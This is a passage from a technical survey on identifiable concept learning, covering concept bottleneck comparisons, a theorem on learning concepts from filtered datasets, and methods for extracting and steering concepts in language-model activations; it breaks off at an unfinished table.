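On action sparsity, the pipeline is more accurate up to 1,000 labels, but both kinds of bottleneck are more accurate by 10,000, and their concepts are already slightly purer at 1,000. On the images, the pipeline leads on both scores at every number of labels. The gap in accuracy at 10,000 labels is modest relative to the standard deviations, which are 0.03 for the pipeline and 0.05 for the ordinary bottleneck. The CEM's concepts became less pure with more labels, as their impurity score rose from 0.36 to 0.49 on the images and from 0.40 to 0.57 on action sparsity. The CEM represents each concept with a list of numbers, which has more room than a single number for information about other concepts.

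A fairly high label accuracy at 20 labels is poor evidence that the pipeline matched latent variables to the right concepts. In the toy data, the answer to a task with ten concepts is "yes" if at least one of two chosen concepts is "yes". If the tasks on action sparsity followed the same rule, with balanced and independent concepts, always answering "yes" would score 0.75, barely below the pipeline's 0.77. With iVAE as the encoder, the pipeline scored 0.73 even though 65% of its pairs were wrong.

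Impurity scores from so few examples are unreliable too. At n = 20, each run had at most 20 test examples. With ten positive and ten negative examples, the AUC of a useless predictor typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.13. For ten concepts, errors of that size in the off-diagonal entries alone give an oracle score of about 0.25. The pipeline's score on action sparsity fell from 0.63 with 20 labels to 0.12 with 10,000, even though nearly all of its pairs were already right with 20 labels. Such errors may explain part of that drop.

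The single-stage estimators had a niche score of 0.50 throughout, which Fokkema and colleagues call perfect. The ordinary bottleneck scored 0.59 on action sparsity with 10,000 labels. But the niche score was also 0.50 for iVAE with random Fourier features and 1,000 labels, even though 27% of the pairs were wrong. In one comparison by Parisini and colleagues, the score moved in the opposite direction to leakage. The oracle score is more informative here because wrong pairs raise it.

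### When the pipeline pays off

The pipeline is most useful when labels are scarce and the observations are complicated. With 10,000 labels, an ordinary bottleneck model can learn its concepts well from observations of 20 numbers, but it does less well on images, where its average concept accuracy was 0.82. The linear estimator reached 0.81 on the same images with 20 labels.

With many labels, the encoder limits performance. On temporal sparsity, the linear estimator's R² with DMS-VAE rose only from 0.41 with 100 labels to 0.43 with 10,000. Its concept accuracy levelled off at 0.74, while the hard bottleneck reached 0.92. A bottleneck model can use extra labels to improve its encoder, whereas the pipeline's encoder stays fixed.

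A weaker encoder also makes the pairing harder. On temporal sparsity, the linear estimator still paired 20% of the yes-or-no concepts wrongly after 10,000 labels when the encoder was TCVAE, a variational autoencoder that only encourages its variables to be independent. With DMS-VAE, it made no errors from 1,000 labels onwards.

Part of the advantage at 20 labels comes from training the encoders on hundreds of thousands of unlabelled observations, which a standard bottleneck model does not use. To measure the causal method's own contribution, one could give the bottleneck model an ordinary encoder trained on the same observations.

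Synthetic data also satisfies assumptions that real data may not. The concepts in the benchmarks are the causal variables or yes-or-no versions of them, so the tests don't measure how the pipeline handles a concept such as "ripe" or "cosy". The labels come from the program that generated the data, so they lack the inconsistencies of human ratings. The datasets also have the sparse effects or intervention logs that the encoders need.

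One toy experiment resembles the cow-and-mountain problem because its yes-or-no concepts are correlated in training but independent in the test. However, it starts from variables that are already separate, so it does not test whether an encoder trained on Swiss photographs would separate the cow from the mountain.

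## Learning chosen concepts as directions without recovering every causal variable

The two-step method recovers all the causal variables before naming any, which is a lot of work if a person wants only a few concepts. A realistic photograph of the block might depend on a thousand variables, including the grain of the table, the shadows and the focus of the lens, while the person cares about only five. In *From Causal to Concept-Based Representation Learning* (2024), Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues propose learning only the chosen concepts, from datasets that people have filtered by those concepts.

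They also point out that vocabularies change. Nobody had the concept of a mobile phone a hundred years ago, so a fixed list of variables may lack a concept that someone wants later. Although nobody can directly intervene on some concepts, such as psychological traits, people can still sort examples by them.

### A concept as a direction

The method assumes that each picture X corresponds to a point Z in a latent space, with X = f(Z). Here f can be any differentiable function that maps different points to different pictures. The coordinates of Z don't have to be causal variables or mean anything on their own.

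An atomic concept is a direction a in this space. Its value for a picture is the weighted sum

$$\langle a, Z\rangle = a_1Z_1 + a_2Z_2 + \dots$$

For example, if the direction for redness is (2, 1, 0), the points (1, 3, 7) and (2, 1, 0) both have a redness of 5. All the points with a redness of 5 form a plane. In general, the points that share a value of a concept form an affine subspace, which is a flat slice that need not pass through the origin. A larger concept combines several atomic ones, as "small dark red object" combines low size with high redness. If the rows of a matrix A are the directions of the atomic concepts and b lists their values, the slice for the larger concept is the set of points Z with AZ = b.

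### Filtering a dataset by a concept

The data consist of one base dataset and several filtered ones. To make a filtered dataset, a person goes through base pictures and keeps those that seem to have a chosen value of a concept, called the target. People judge imprecisely, so the definition includes noise:

$$p_C(z) \propto p(z)\prod_k q\big((Az-b)_k\big)$$

Here p is the density of the base dataset, and q is a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ². With σ = 1 and a target redness of 2, this amounts to keeping every picture with a redness of 2, about 61% of those with 3, and about 1% of those with 5.

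Filtering can take far more human effort than labelling a few pictures. If redness follows a standard bell curve, the target is its average, and σ is 0.1, a person keeps about one picture in ten. Adding a second, independent concept to the filter lowers that to about one in a hundred. Collecting 5,000 such pictures, the number per dataset in Rajendran and colleagues' simulations, would mean looking at about 500,000. The method is more practical when the data has already been sorted, and Rajendran and colleagues give the examples of image captions and of hospitals that admit patients by the severity of their condition.

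### The n + 2 theorem

Suppose a person wants to learn n atomic concepts. We can describe the filters with two matrices, E and V, each with a row for every filtered dataset and a column for every concept. If dataset e has a filter on concept i, E_ei is 1/σ² and V_ei is the target divided by σ². Otherwise, both entries are zero.

The theorem requires linearly independent directions, a filter on every concept in at least one dataset, and bell-curve noise of the same width in all the filters. It also has two diversity conditions:

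- The matrix E has rank n, and there are weights w, one per filtered dataset, such that wᵀE = 0 and every entry of wᵀV differs from zero.
- For every two concepts, some dataset has a filter on the first but not on the second, and another has a filter on the second but not on the first.

Under these conditions, any two models that fit all the datasets agree on the value of each concept, up to the order of the concepts and a straight-line conversion:

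$$\langle \tilde a_{\pi(i)}, \tilde Z\rangle = \lambda_i\big(\langle a_i, Z\rangle + t_i\big)$$

The tildes mark the second model, π reorders the concepts, λ_i changes the scale, and t_i changes the starting point. The theorem doesn't require a record of which concepts each dataset was filtered by, though such a record helps to name the learned concepts.

The data do not determine the concept directions, because we can stretch or skew the latent space and adjust f to compensate. The directions for two concepts can be at right angles in one model and at 45 degrees in another that fits equally well, so the angle between them is not evidence of how closely the concepts are related.

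The following filters for redness (first column) and size (second column) meet both diversity conditions, with σ = 1:

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\3&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first dataset contains blocks with redness near 1, the second blocks with size near 1, and the third blocks with redness near 3 and size near 2. The weights w = (1, 1, −1) give wᵀE = (0, 0) and wᵀV = (−2, −1). The first two datasets satisfy the condition on pairs.

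Now suppose that every dataset has a filter on both concepts:

$$E=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has rank 1, and no dataset separates redness from size. The two concepts cannot be told apart here because each filter depends only on the distance between a picture's pair of values and the target pair, and rotating all the pairs together preserves these distances. A model that uses the scaled sum and difference of redness and size therefore fits just as well, as happened with photographs alone.

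### How the log-odds reveal the concepts

The proof compares how common a picture is in a filtered dataset and in the base dataset. Writing c_i for the value of concept i, the logarithm of this ratio (the log-odds) is

$$\ln p_e(Z)-\ln p(Z) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(-\tfrac12 E_{ei}\,c_i^2 + V_{ei}\,c_i\Big) + \text{constant}$$

The base density cancels in the log-odds, whatever its shape. The function f also cancels, because it changes both densities by the same factor. The log-odds therefore depend only on the chosen concepts, and we can estimate these log-odds from the pictures alone.

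In the example with redness r and size s, the log-odds tell us a picture's squared distance from each target:

$$D_1=(r-1)^2, \quad D_2=(s-1)^2, \quad D_3=(r-3)^2+(s-2)^2$$

Suppose that a picture has D₁ = 1, D₂ = 9 and D₃ = 5. Its redness must be 0 or 2, and its size must be −2 or 4, because a distance does not show on which side of the target the picture lies. Combining the distances with the weights (1, 1, −1) cancels the squares:

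$$D_1 + D_2 - D_3 = 4r + 2s - 11$$

The left side is 5, so 4r + 2s = 16. Of the four possible pairs, only a redness of 2 and a size of 4 satisfy this.

This calculation used known filters and targets, but in the proof we have to recover them first. We start by finding the pictures with the highest log-odds. For the first dataset, these all have a redness of 1, so they form a slice with one dimension fewer than the latent space. If we add the log-odds of the first and third datasets, the pictures with the highest sum form a slice with two dimensions fewer, because those datasets together filter on two concepts. We can recover the matrix E, up to the order of its columns, by comparing the slices for every combination of datasets.

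The proof compares two targets for redness while holding the other concepts fixed, using the datasets without a filter on redness. By the condition on pairs, each of the other concepts has a filter in one of these datasets. Moving from one target to the other then lowers the log-odds by half the squared difference between them, a drop of 2 for the targets 1 and 3. Once the filters and targets are known, the condition on the weights implies that the two models give the concepts the same values.

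The proof by Rajendran and colleagues uses the log-odds at every point of the latent space, so every combination of concepts has to occur at least occasionally in the base dataset. This is an assumption about the base distribution, though they say they make none. If every Swiss photograph of a cow contains a mountain, filtering cannot produce a photograph of a cow without a mountain. The theorem also assumes the distributions are known exactly, so it gives no bound on the error with a finite number of pictures.

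### Seven datasets instead of a thousand

For n concepts, the condition on the weights requires at least n + 1 filtered datasets, or n + 2 datasets counting the base one. This number is typically enough if the filters are varied and the targets are chosen at random. Five concepts therefore need about seven datasets, even if the latent space has 1,000 dimensions. Recovering all 1,000 variables by intervening on one at a time would take about 1,000 datasets.

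This approach needs fewer datasets because it learns fewer concepts. Learning all 1,000 this way would take 1,002 datasets. The saving also depends on the method it is compared with. If each intervention can fix many variables at once, Lee and colleagues' condition would require only 13 interventional datasets for 1,000 variables, although their result assumes linear mixing.

Seven datasets are enough for five concepts only if some filters combine concepts. The condition on the weights implies that each concept needs filters in at least two datasets, with different targets. With one concept per filter, five concepts need ten filtered datasets, or 11 datasets in total. Rajendran and colleagues obtain the same number, 2n + 1 for n concepts, by adapting the proof for iVAE, which also lets the width of the noise differ between datasets.

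To use only seven datasets, we could filter by concepts 1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 5, 5 and 1, and concept 1 alone. But filtering by two concepts rejects more pictures. At the rates calculated above (one picture in ten kept for one concept and one in a hundred for two), collecting these six filtered datasets separately would require looking at about five times as many pictures as collecting ten with one concept each. The number of datasets is therefore a poor measure of human effort.

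### Learning the concepts with classifiers

The estimator trains one classifier per filtered dataset to tell its pictures from those in the base dataset. An ideal classifier of this kind outputs the log-odds, so Rajendran and colleagues give its last layer the same form:

$$g_e(X) = \alpha_e - \sum_{k=1}^{n}\beta_{ek}\,h_k(X)^2 + \sum_{k=1}^{n}\gamma_{ek}\,h_k(X)$$

All the classifiers share an encoder h with n outputs, one for each concept, but each classifier has its own parameters α, β and γ. A penalty on β encourages each classifier to use few concepts. The method is contrastive, meaning it learns by comparing datasets. It has no decoder, so the encoder doesn't need to store details, such as the grain of the table, that would only help rebuild the picture.

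They tested the estimator on simulated data, using n + 1 filtered datasets of 5,000 samples each. The table gives averages over five runs. The mean correlation is between each concept and the one learned variable paired with it, while R² is the share of the concepts' variance that the learned variables explain.

| Concepts | Latent dimensions | R², linear mixing | R², nonlinear | Mean correlation, linear | Mean correlation, nonlinear |
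|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 25 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

In the three smaller settings, R² is between 0.94 and 0.99. The mean correlation is often lower, which suggests that the encoder found the right information but did not fully separate the concepts. For example, with three concepts and linear mixing, a typical correlation of 0.86 means a single learned variable explains about 74% of a concept's variance, so reaching an R² of 0.99 requires combining several learned variables.

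Results were worst with 25 latent dimensions, although the numbers of concepts and datasets had not changed. The number of datasets in the theorem does not depend on the latent dimension, but the accuracy from 5,000 samples apparently does. The experiments may also not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Rajendran and colleagues describe the concepts in the filters as atomic, and if each dataset had a filter on only one concept, n + 1 datasets would not meet the condition on the weights.

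They also looked for concept directions in two versions of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with captions. Using labelled pictures of simple 3D scenes, they fitted a direction for each property and measured new pictures along it. This worked well for shape. In one version, cubes averaged 8.2, cylinders 2.9, balls −3.6 and ellipsoids −11.8, with standard deviations between 1.4 and 3.1.

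Hue worked less well, and Rajendran and colleagues suggest that it may not be an atomic concept. Hues form a circle, and in the same version of CLIP, objects with opposite hues (0 and 0.5) averaged −0.3 and −0.5. A single direction therefore cannot distinguish these hues. The direction for the scene's orientation mostly measured how far the scene was turned, not whether it was turned left or right. These tests support treating concepts as directions, but because they used labels for every property, they do not test whether filtered datasets can recover them.

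### Comparing classes of objects

Ordinary class labels can sometimes take the place of filters. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng, Xie and Zhang, 2025) proves that comparing two classes separates the concepts that only one of them has from all the concepts of the other. In the paper's example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "ocean" and "shell". Comparing the two classes separates "shell" from the three shark concepts, but "predator" and "sleek body" may remain mixed with each other.

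Separating every concept that varies between classes requires a condition called structural diversity. For each concept, there must be a set of classes in which only one class has that concept and the other classes together have all the remaining concepts. This is equivalent to the condition on pairs in the n + 2 theorem, with classes in place of filters. Adding a sleek fish that is not a predator would meet the condition for "predator", because the turtle and the fish together have every other concept. But if every breed of dog is furry and barks, comparing breeds cannot separate "furry" from "barks". Concepts that don't vary between classes, such as the lighting, stay together in one block unless further conditions hold.

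Zheng and colleagues do not assume that concepts are linear or that noise is Gaussian, but they recover each concept only up to an invertible function, so the matching step has to fit a nonlinear function. They also require the concepts to be independent within each class, whereas the n + 2 theorem allows them to depend on one another. Their proof takes derivatives with respect to the class variables, which treats those variables as continuous, although the class labels in their experiments are binary.

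In photographs of clothes, changing one learned variable at a time altered a pullover's sleeve length, torso length or shoulder width. The researchers chose these names for the variables after looking at the pictures, so the test shows that the variables are recognisable but does not measure how well each one isolates a single feature.

### Two general frameworks from 2026

The log-odds argument also works for other kinds of data. *Concept Modulation Models*, by Yi, Lu and colleagues (2026), covers any model in which an observed attribute, such as a filter, a class or an intervention, changes the distribution of hidden concepts. They call the log-density ratio between two attributes an attribute potential. If two models fit the same data, some transformation converts the concepts of one into those of the other and preserves every potential. Proving identifiability then only requires showing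 that the only transformations that preserve the potentials are harmless ones, such as reordering the concepts.

In one example, each potential is a linear function of the concepts. If the potentials vary in every direction, the data determine the concepts up to an invertible linear map and a shift. If they vary in only some directions, the guarantee still holds for the part of the concept space in those directions, which gives another way to learn part of a representation without recovering the rest.

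Yi and colleagues also show when a model can predict data for an attribute it has never seen. With the filters of Rajendran and colleagues, the log-odds for "red" and "large" add. So if a picture is twice as common among red objects as in the base dataset, and three times as common among large ones, it is six times as common among large red objects, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The framework does not cover interventions that fix a variable at an exact value, because most pictures then have zero probability, whose logarithm is undefined.

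Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, study the case without filters, classes or labels. Their main theorem shows that a transformation can make the concepts ambiguous only if the assumptions about the concepts' distribution and the assumptions about the mixing both allow it. For example, when the mixing is linear and the concepts are independent with a variance of one, both sets of assumptions allow rotations if all the concepts are normally distributed. If at most one concept is normally distributed, the only transformations both allow are reordering and changes of sign.

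The theorem also applies to sparse concepts, which are absent from most pictures. Suppose a network stores three concepts as three directions in a plane, and each picture contains only one of them. The data lie along three lines, which reveal the directions. If each picture could contain two concepts, the points would spread over the plane and the lines would be hard to distinguish. In general, the directions are identifiable up to order and scale if each picture contains at most s concepts and every set of 2s directions is linearly independent.

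Squires and Ravikumar say that sparse autoencoders, which look for such directions in a network's activity, commonly use a looser model without this guarantee. Like the n + 2 theorem, their results assume that the data distribution is known exactly. They leave open what happens when the assumptions are wrong.

### What is lost without causal variables

Learning concepts from filtered data does not produce a causal graph. Suppose position and light each have a variance of one, and their correlation is −0.8. The lamp may cause this correlation, or someone may choose where to put the block according to how bright the light is. Both explanations can produce the same base dataset and therefore the same filtered datasets, because a filter depends only on the base density and the concepts' values.

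The explanations differ in what they predict about interventions, and more filtered pictures cannot show which is right. If someone uses a dimmer to lower the light by one unit, the block stays where it is under the first explanation, but under the second it ends up 0.8 units further from the lamp on average.

Rajendran and colleagues accept this loss and suggest learning concepts on top of a causal model as future work. They also describe another kind of dataset, in which a concept's value does not depend on the rest of the picture, roughly as it would be after a random intervention. They chose filtering instead because it is closer to how people collect data. Even a causal graph would not give a single prediction for a concept like total cholesterol, because its effect depends on how someone changes it.

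## Applying the approach to language-model activations

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each of its layers computes a vector of numbers, called an activation vector, for every token. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, each vector has 768 numbers. To look for concepts in these activations, researchers treat the activation vector, rather than a photograph, as the observation X. The language model is already trained, so the first step is to learn a second, smaller map from its activations to separate variables M.

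Applying the approach to language-model activations is harder than applying it to the block photographs. Texts don't come from a rendering program, so nobody has a list of the causal variables behind them, let alone their true values. The number of possible concepts is also enormous, because a text has a language, a topic, a tone and a tense, and may mention any person or place. People have labels for only a few of these concepts.

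Most methods make the problem simpler by assuming that the model stores concepts linearly:

$$X = AG$$

Each column of the matrix A is then the direction for one concept. But if there are more concepts than dimensions in X, different concept values can give the same activation, so A cannot be inverted. Sparse autoencoders, the standard unsupervised tool, represent each activation using only a few of their variables, but usually without a guarantee that these variables match the concepts. Several newer methods borrow assumptions from causal representation learning to provide this guarantee.

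### An early steering test

If a concept is a direction, adding that direction to an activation should change the concept. This is called steering. The 2024 paper that contains the n + 2 theorem for concepts in filtered datasets also includes a steering experiment, which aimed to make the answers of the 2023 model LLaMA 7B more truthful.

An existing technique estimates a direction for truth in a language model's activations. It takes pairs of true and false answers to the same questions and averages the differences between their activations. The answers in a pair also differ in wording and length, but these differences should roughly cancel in the average. Steering matrices, a new version of this technique, give more weight to pairs that resemble the text the model is processing.

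| Version of LLaMA 7B | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Language-modelling loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 25.7% | 2.16 |
| Earlier steering vector | 28.8% | 2.41 |
| Steering matrices | 29.5% | 2.61 |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The loss measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so steering made the model slightly more truthful and noticeably worse at its original task. The steering matrices also changed the model's predictions more than the earlier vector did, so it is hard to attribute the extra 0.7 points to a better direction. The researchers presented the test as a proof of concept, and it required pairs of answers already labeled true or false.

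### Differences between paired texts

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use pairs of texts without labels that record which concepts changed. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts (the opening adjective, the colour and the texture) and share the shape and the object.

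The method subtracts one activation from the other. Concepts that stay the same cancel out, which leaves

$$\Delta X = A_V\,\Delta G_V$$

where V is the set of concepts that change in at least some pairs. This reduces the problem of having too many concepts, since only those in V need to fit into the activation's dimensions. A linear encoder r then turns the difference into a list of concept changes, and a linear decoder q rebuilds the difference from the list:

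$$\min_{r,q}\; \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta X - q(r(\Delta X))\|^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\|r(\Delta X)\|_0 \le \beta$$

‖·‖₀ counts nonzero entries, so β limits the average number of concepts the encoder can use to explain a pair. In practice, training limits the sum of the absolute values instead, which is easier to optimise.

Without the limit, the data determine the variables only up to an invertible linear map, so each learned direction could change every concept in V. The limit helps because mixing concepts makes the changes less sparse. Suppose a third of the pairs differ only in sentiment, a third only in topic, and a third in both. The average number of changes is (1 + 1 + 2)/3, or about 1.3. A network that stored the sum and the difference of sentiment and topic would need two changes for nearly every pair, so a limit set at that average excludes it.

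Joshi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the changes up to permutation and scaling if β equals the true average. The proof also requires that, for each concept in V, every other concept changes in at least one pair that leaves that concept fixed. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously. Without this last condition, suppose that sentiment and topic each go up by exactly 1 whenever they change. A network could store sentiment minus topic as its first variable and topic as its second. Pairs that change only sentiment use one variable, pairs that change only topic use two, and pairs that change both use one, because the first variable stays at zero. The average is again 1.3, so sparsity cannot exclude this mixture. Yes-or-no concepts could come close to this case.

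The true average is unknown for real text, so the researchers train several copies of the autoencoder from different starting points and choose a value of β at which the copies agree.

The experiments tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google. GemmaScope is a published collection of ordinary sparse autoencoders for the same model. The scores below are the average correlation between each concept and its best-matching learned variable.

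| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words translated from English to French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words translated to or from French or German | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy (flattering the user) | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Gender in short biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

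The new method did best on the word lists, which had only 100 to 200 pairs and closely matched the theory. On the four real datasets, the labelled probe scored higher each time, often by a wide margin. On the smaller Pythia-70M, an ordinary sparse autoencoder also beat the new method on sycophancy (0.49 to 0.43).

The experiments on language models also depart from the theorem by using as many learned variables as the activation has numbers. The theorem assumes one variable per changing concept, but nobody knows how many concepts change in real text. Joshi and colleagues suggest that users could pair texts at random, but they tested the method on benchmarks with deliberately contrasting pairs. Two random texts may differ in so many concepts that V no longer fits into the activation.

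The learned directions can steer the model without further training. For the biographies, the researchers used gender labels to choose one direction, which is a small version of the matching step. Adding this direction made the model write more female pronouns after prompts such as one about the CEO of a technology start-up, and it took a weaker intervention than with GemmaScope's direction. A direction for French that was learned from words for occupations also worked on words for household objects.

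### Concepts that separate a model's behaviours

Someone may care only about the concepts that affect a certain behaviour, such as refusing a request. Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*, therefore group prompts by how the model responds to them. In their example, a model predicts from a biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It tends to answer yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for middle-income occupations it answers yes more often for men. This gives four classes of behaviour, which depend on occupation and gender.

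The method assumes a simple causal model of the behaviour, in the spirit of causal abstraction, but nobody has to write the model down. In that model, the probability of each class must come from applying a softmax to weighted sums of the concepts. For each concept, there must also be two classes that differ only in that concept. For example, changing only gender moves a biography between the two medium-income classes.

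Training combines two objectives. The encoder compresses the activation into a few variables that predict the class. Then, for classes k and l, the method guesses a shift δ with only one entry that is not zero, and looks for a pair of examples that differ by this shift:

$$\min_{i \in k,\; j \in l}\; \|M^{(j)} - M^{(i)} - \delta_{kl}\|^2$$

Together, the shifts must cover all the variables. Goyal and colleagues prove that the first objective recovers the concepts up to a linear map and a constant offset, and that adding the second recovers them up to permutation and scaling.

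The second objective requires only one suitable pair for every two classes. This requirement is weak if the concepts vary continuously, because a dense set of examples contains pairs that differ along almost any direction, including one that mixes gender and occupation. The requirement is stricter for concepts with only a few values.

The income test used real biographies, but the researchers simulated the answers from gender and three levels of occupation, so they knew the true concepts. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the learned variables had an average correlation of 0.81 with those concepts, compared with 0.54 when training used only reconstruction and prediction. The method scored 0.86 for disentanglement on a scale from 0 to 1. The best pair of variables from sparse autoencoders with 32,000 variables scored 0.76, even though the researchers used the true concepts to select that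 pair.

The researchers also studied real refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. The prompts were harmful, harmless, or harmless but alarming, like a question about how to kill a computer process. They gave the method only three classes, based on the probability of refusal, and it learned two variables. Harmful and alarming prompts differed mainly along one variable, and alarming and harmless prompts along the other. The researchers interpret these variables as harmfulness and topic, but have no true values to check these names against. They acknowledge that the sparsity assumption is hard to verify.

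Despite the method's name, training only compares examples and does not change any activations. "Causal" describes the model that the method assumes.

### Concepts that influence later tokens

Both of these methods treat each text as a single vector. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the whole sequence of tokens, much as DMS-VAE uses the frames of a video. They assume that

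$$X_t = A\,G_t, \qquad G_t = \sum_{\tau \ge 1} B_\tau\, G_{t-\tau} + W G_t + N_t$$

The matrix B_τ contains the effects of concepts from τ tokens earlier, and W contains the effects of concepts on one another within the same token. N_t is independent noise.

An autoencoder estimates the concepts, and the noise is the part of the concepts that B and W don't predict. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus two penalties, one on the size of the noise and one on the entries of B and W. The noise penalty corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The researchers avoid a bell curve because it would allow rotations.

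If the true graph of effects is sparse enough and the concepts' distributions vary enough with the past, the method recovers the concepts up to permutation and scaling. It also recovers the causal graph if concepts that are directly linked within a token do not have exactly the same causes in earlier tokens.

The linear model greatly simplifies a language model, but it makes the computation feasible. Earlier methods for such data calculate how every variable responds to every other, and repeat this millions of times. One ran out of memory above 200 variables, and another could not go beyond 16. In a linear model, B and W give these responses directly. On simulated data with up to 1,024 variables, the average correlation between the estimated and true variables stayed at about 0.9.

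Song and colleagues then trained the model on 50 million tokens processed by Pythia-160M. In legal texts, a variable for "appeals" predicted a later one for "affirmed", the term for a higher court confirming a decision. The coefficient for this link was 20 times the standard deviation of all the coefficients. When they fitted a regression to the variables of an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the ratio was only 0.5. Part of the gap may come from the penalty, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so makes the rest stand out. The method did about as well as existing ones on standard benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which don't measure relations between concepts.

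The theorem assumes that the mixing can be undone, so its guarantee doesn't cover the main experiments, which used 3,072 variables for activations of 768 numbers. The coefficients come from ordinary text, so they show that "affirmed" tends to follow "appeals", but not that editing the "appeals" variable inside the model would change the "affirmed" variable.

### Concepts as probabilities

The linear formula X = AG leaves open what the numbers in G measure. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, derive an answer from the way language models learn to predict the next token. They treat each concept as a variable with a few separate values, such as past or present tense, and show that

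$$X \approx A\,\big[\log P(G_1 \mid \text{text});\, \dots;\, \log P(G_\ell \mid \text{text})\big] + b$$

The activation is thus approximately a linear mixture of log-probabilities, one for each value of each concept. The result has three conditions:

- The model's output weights for different tokens must point in enough different directions.
- The text must almost determine its concepts, so that little uncertainty H remains.
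- Learning the next token must hardly change the probabilities of the concepts. The difference between any two tokens in this respect, on a scale from 0 to 1, has to shrink faster than 1/|log H| as H goes to zero.

The last condition is demanding. With H = 0.01, 1/|log H| is about 0.22, and the difference has to be much smaller than that. But the text is probably French if the next word is "magnifique" and probably English if it is "magnificent", so the difference for these two words is close to 1. A single concept that depends strongly on the token is enough to violate the condition, although Liu and colleagues consider the condition reasonable because most tokens relate to only a few concepts.

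The method recovers the log-probabilities by training an autoencoder with a linear encoder, a normalisation step and a linear decoder. There are usually more concept values than numbers in the activation, so many solutions fit, and a penalty during training favours those with few active concepts. The penalty has to apply to the probabilities rather than their logarithms. A probability of 0.99 has a logarithm of −0.01 and a probability of 0.01 has a logarithm of −4.6, so pushing logarithms towards zero would make every concept look present. To convert the logarithms to probabilities, the method uses a function that is similar to the exponential but more stable in training.

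The theorem describes the mixture but does not prove that this autoencoder undoes it. For that, the researchers rely on older results about sparse mixtures, and they say real applications often violate the conditions those results require.

The researchers compared the learned variables with estimates from labelled classifiers for 27 concepts, using text pairs that differ in only one concept. The best version had correlations of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 across several models, compared with 0.6 to 0.7 for sparse autoencoders. They also trained small classifiers on the learned variables with between 4 and 128 labels, a procedure close to this report's matching step. Across 113 datasets, the learned variables often did better, but the differences were not statistically significant. The learned variables did better in nearly all tests on eight further datasets whose test examples differed from the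 training examples.

| Method | Data | Main assumption | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse shift autoencoder | Pairs of texts | Pairs that leave a concept fixed change all the others between them | Concept changes, up to permutation and scaling |
| Causal differentiating concepts | Prompts grouped by the model's response | Each concept alone separates two of the groups | Concepts, up to permutation and scaling |
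| Temporal-instantaneous model | Sequences of tokens | Concepts have few, linear effects on one another | The same, and the causal graph under a further condition |
| Concept Component Analysis | Ordinary text | The text almost determines its concepts | The form of the mixture, but not its separation |

### When sentiment and topic always change together

Suppose that someone studies a model using only two kinds of text, negative restaurant reviews and positive film reviews. Sentiment and topic then always change together. To keep the numbers simple, let an activation have two entries, with a sentiment direction of (2, 1) and a topic direction of (1, 3). Going from a restaurant review to a film review raises both concepts by 1, so the activation changes by

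$$(2, 1) + (1, 3) = (3, 4)$$

The directions (3, 0) and (0, 4) have the same sum as the true directions for sentiment, (2, 1), and topic, (1, 3), so they explain every pair equally well. If the person mistakes (3, 0) for the sentiment direction and adds it to an activation, they raise the true sentiment by 1.8 but also lower the topic by 0.6, because 1.8 × (2, 1) − 0.6 × (1, 3) = (3, 0).

As with the cow and the mountain, neither labels nor more examples of the same kinds would help separate the concepts. Grouping the reviews by the model's behaviour doesn't help either, because the probability that a review is positive always equals the probability that it is about a film.

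If the two concepts still change together but by varying amounts, the pairs determine the plane that contains both directions. But a sparse shift autoencoder can't separate the directions, because describing each pair takes two changes whether it uses the true concepts or almost any mixture of them. A method that also assumes, for example, that the amounts are independent and not normally distributed might separate them.

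Adding pairs that differ only in sentiment reveals the direction (2, 1), so the person can steer sentiment correctly. But the learned variable for sentiment may still contain some topic, because the mixture "sentiment plus half of topic" changes whenever sentiment does and is therefore just as sparse. Ruling out this mixture requires pairs in which only the topic changes.

The language model may well store the two concepts separately, since its training data included praise for restaurants and complaints about films. The problem is the person's choice of texts. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what interpretability research can establish, uses the same pair of concepts to argue that what can be identified depends on the available interactions. It gives the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but they respond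 differently to a magnet.

On this view, a guarantee describes which explanations remain possible after all the available comparisons and edits. It doesn't have to refer to a list of true variables, which nobody has for a language model. This view fits the review example well, because a new kind of text changes what a researcher can find without changing the model.

### What different kinds of evidence support

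The position paper also discusses what a researcher may claim after finding a variable. It applies computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of evidence (association, intervention and counterfactual) to a model that refuses some requests.

| Evidence | Test | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
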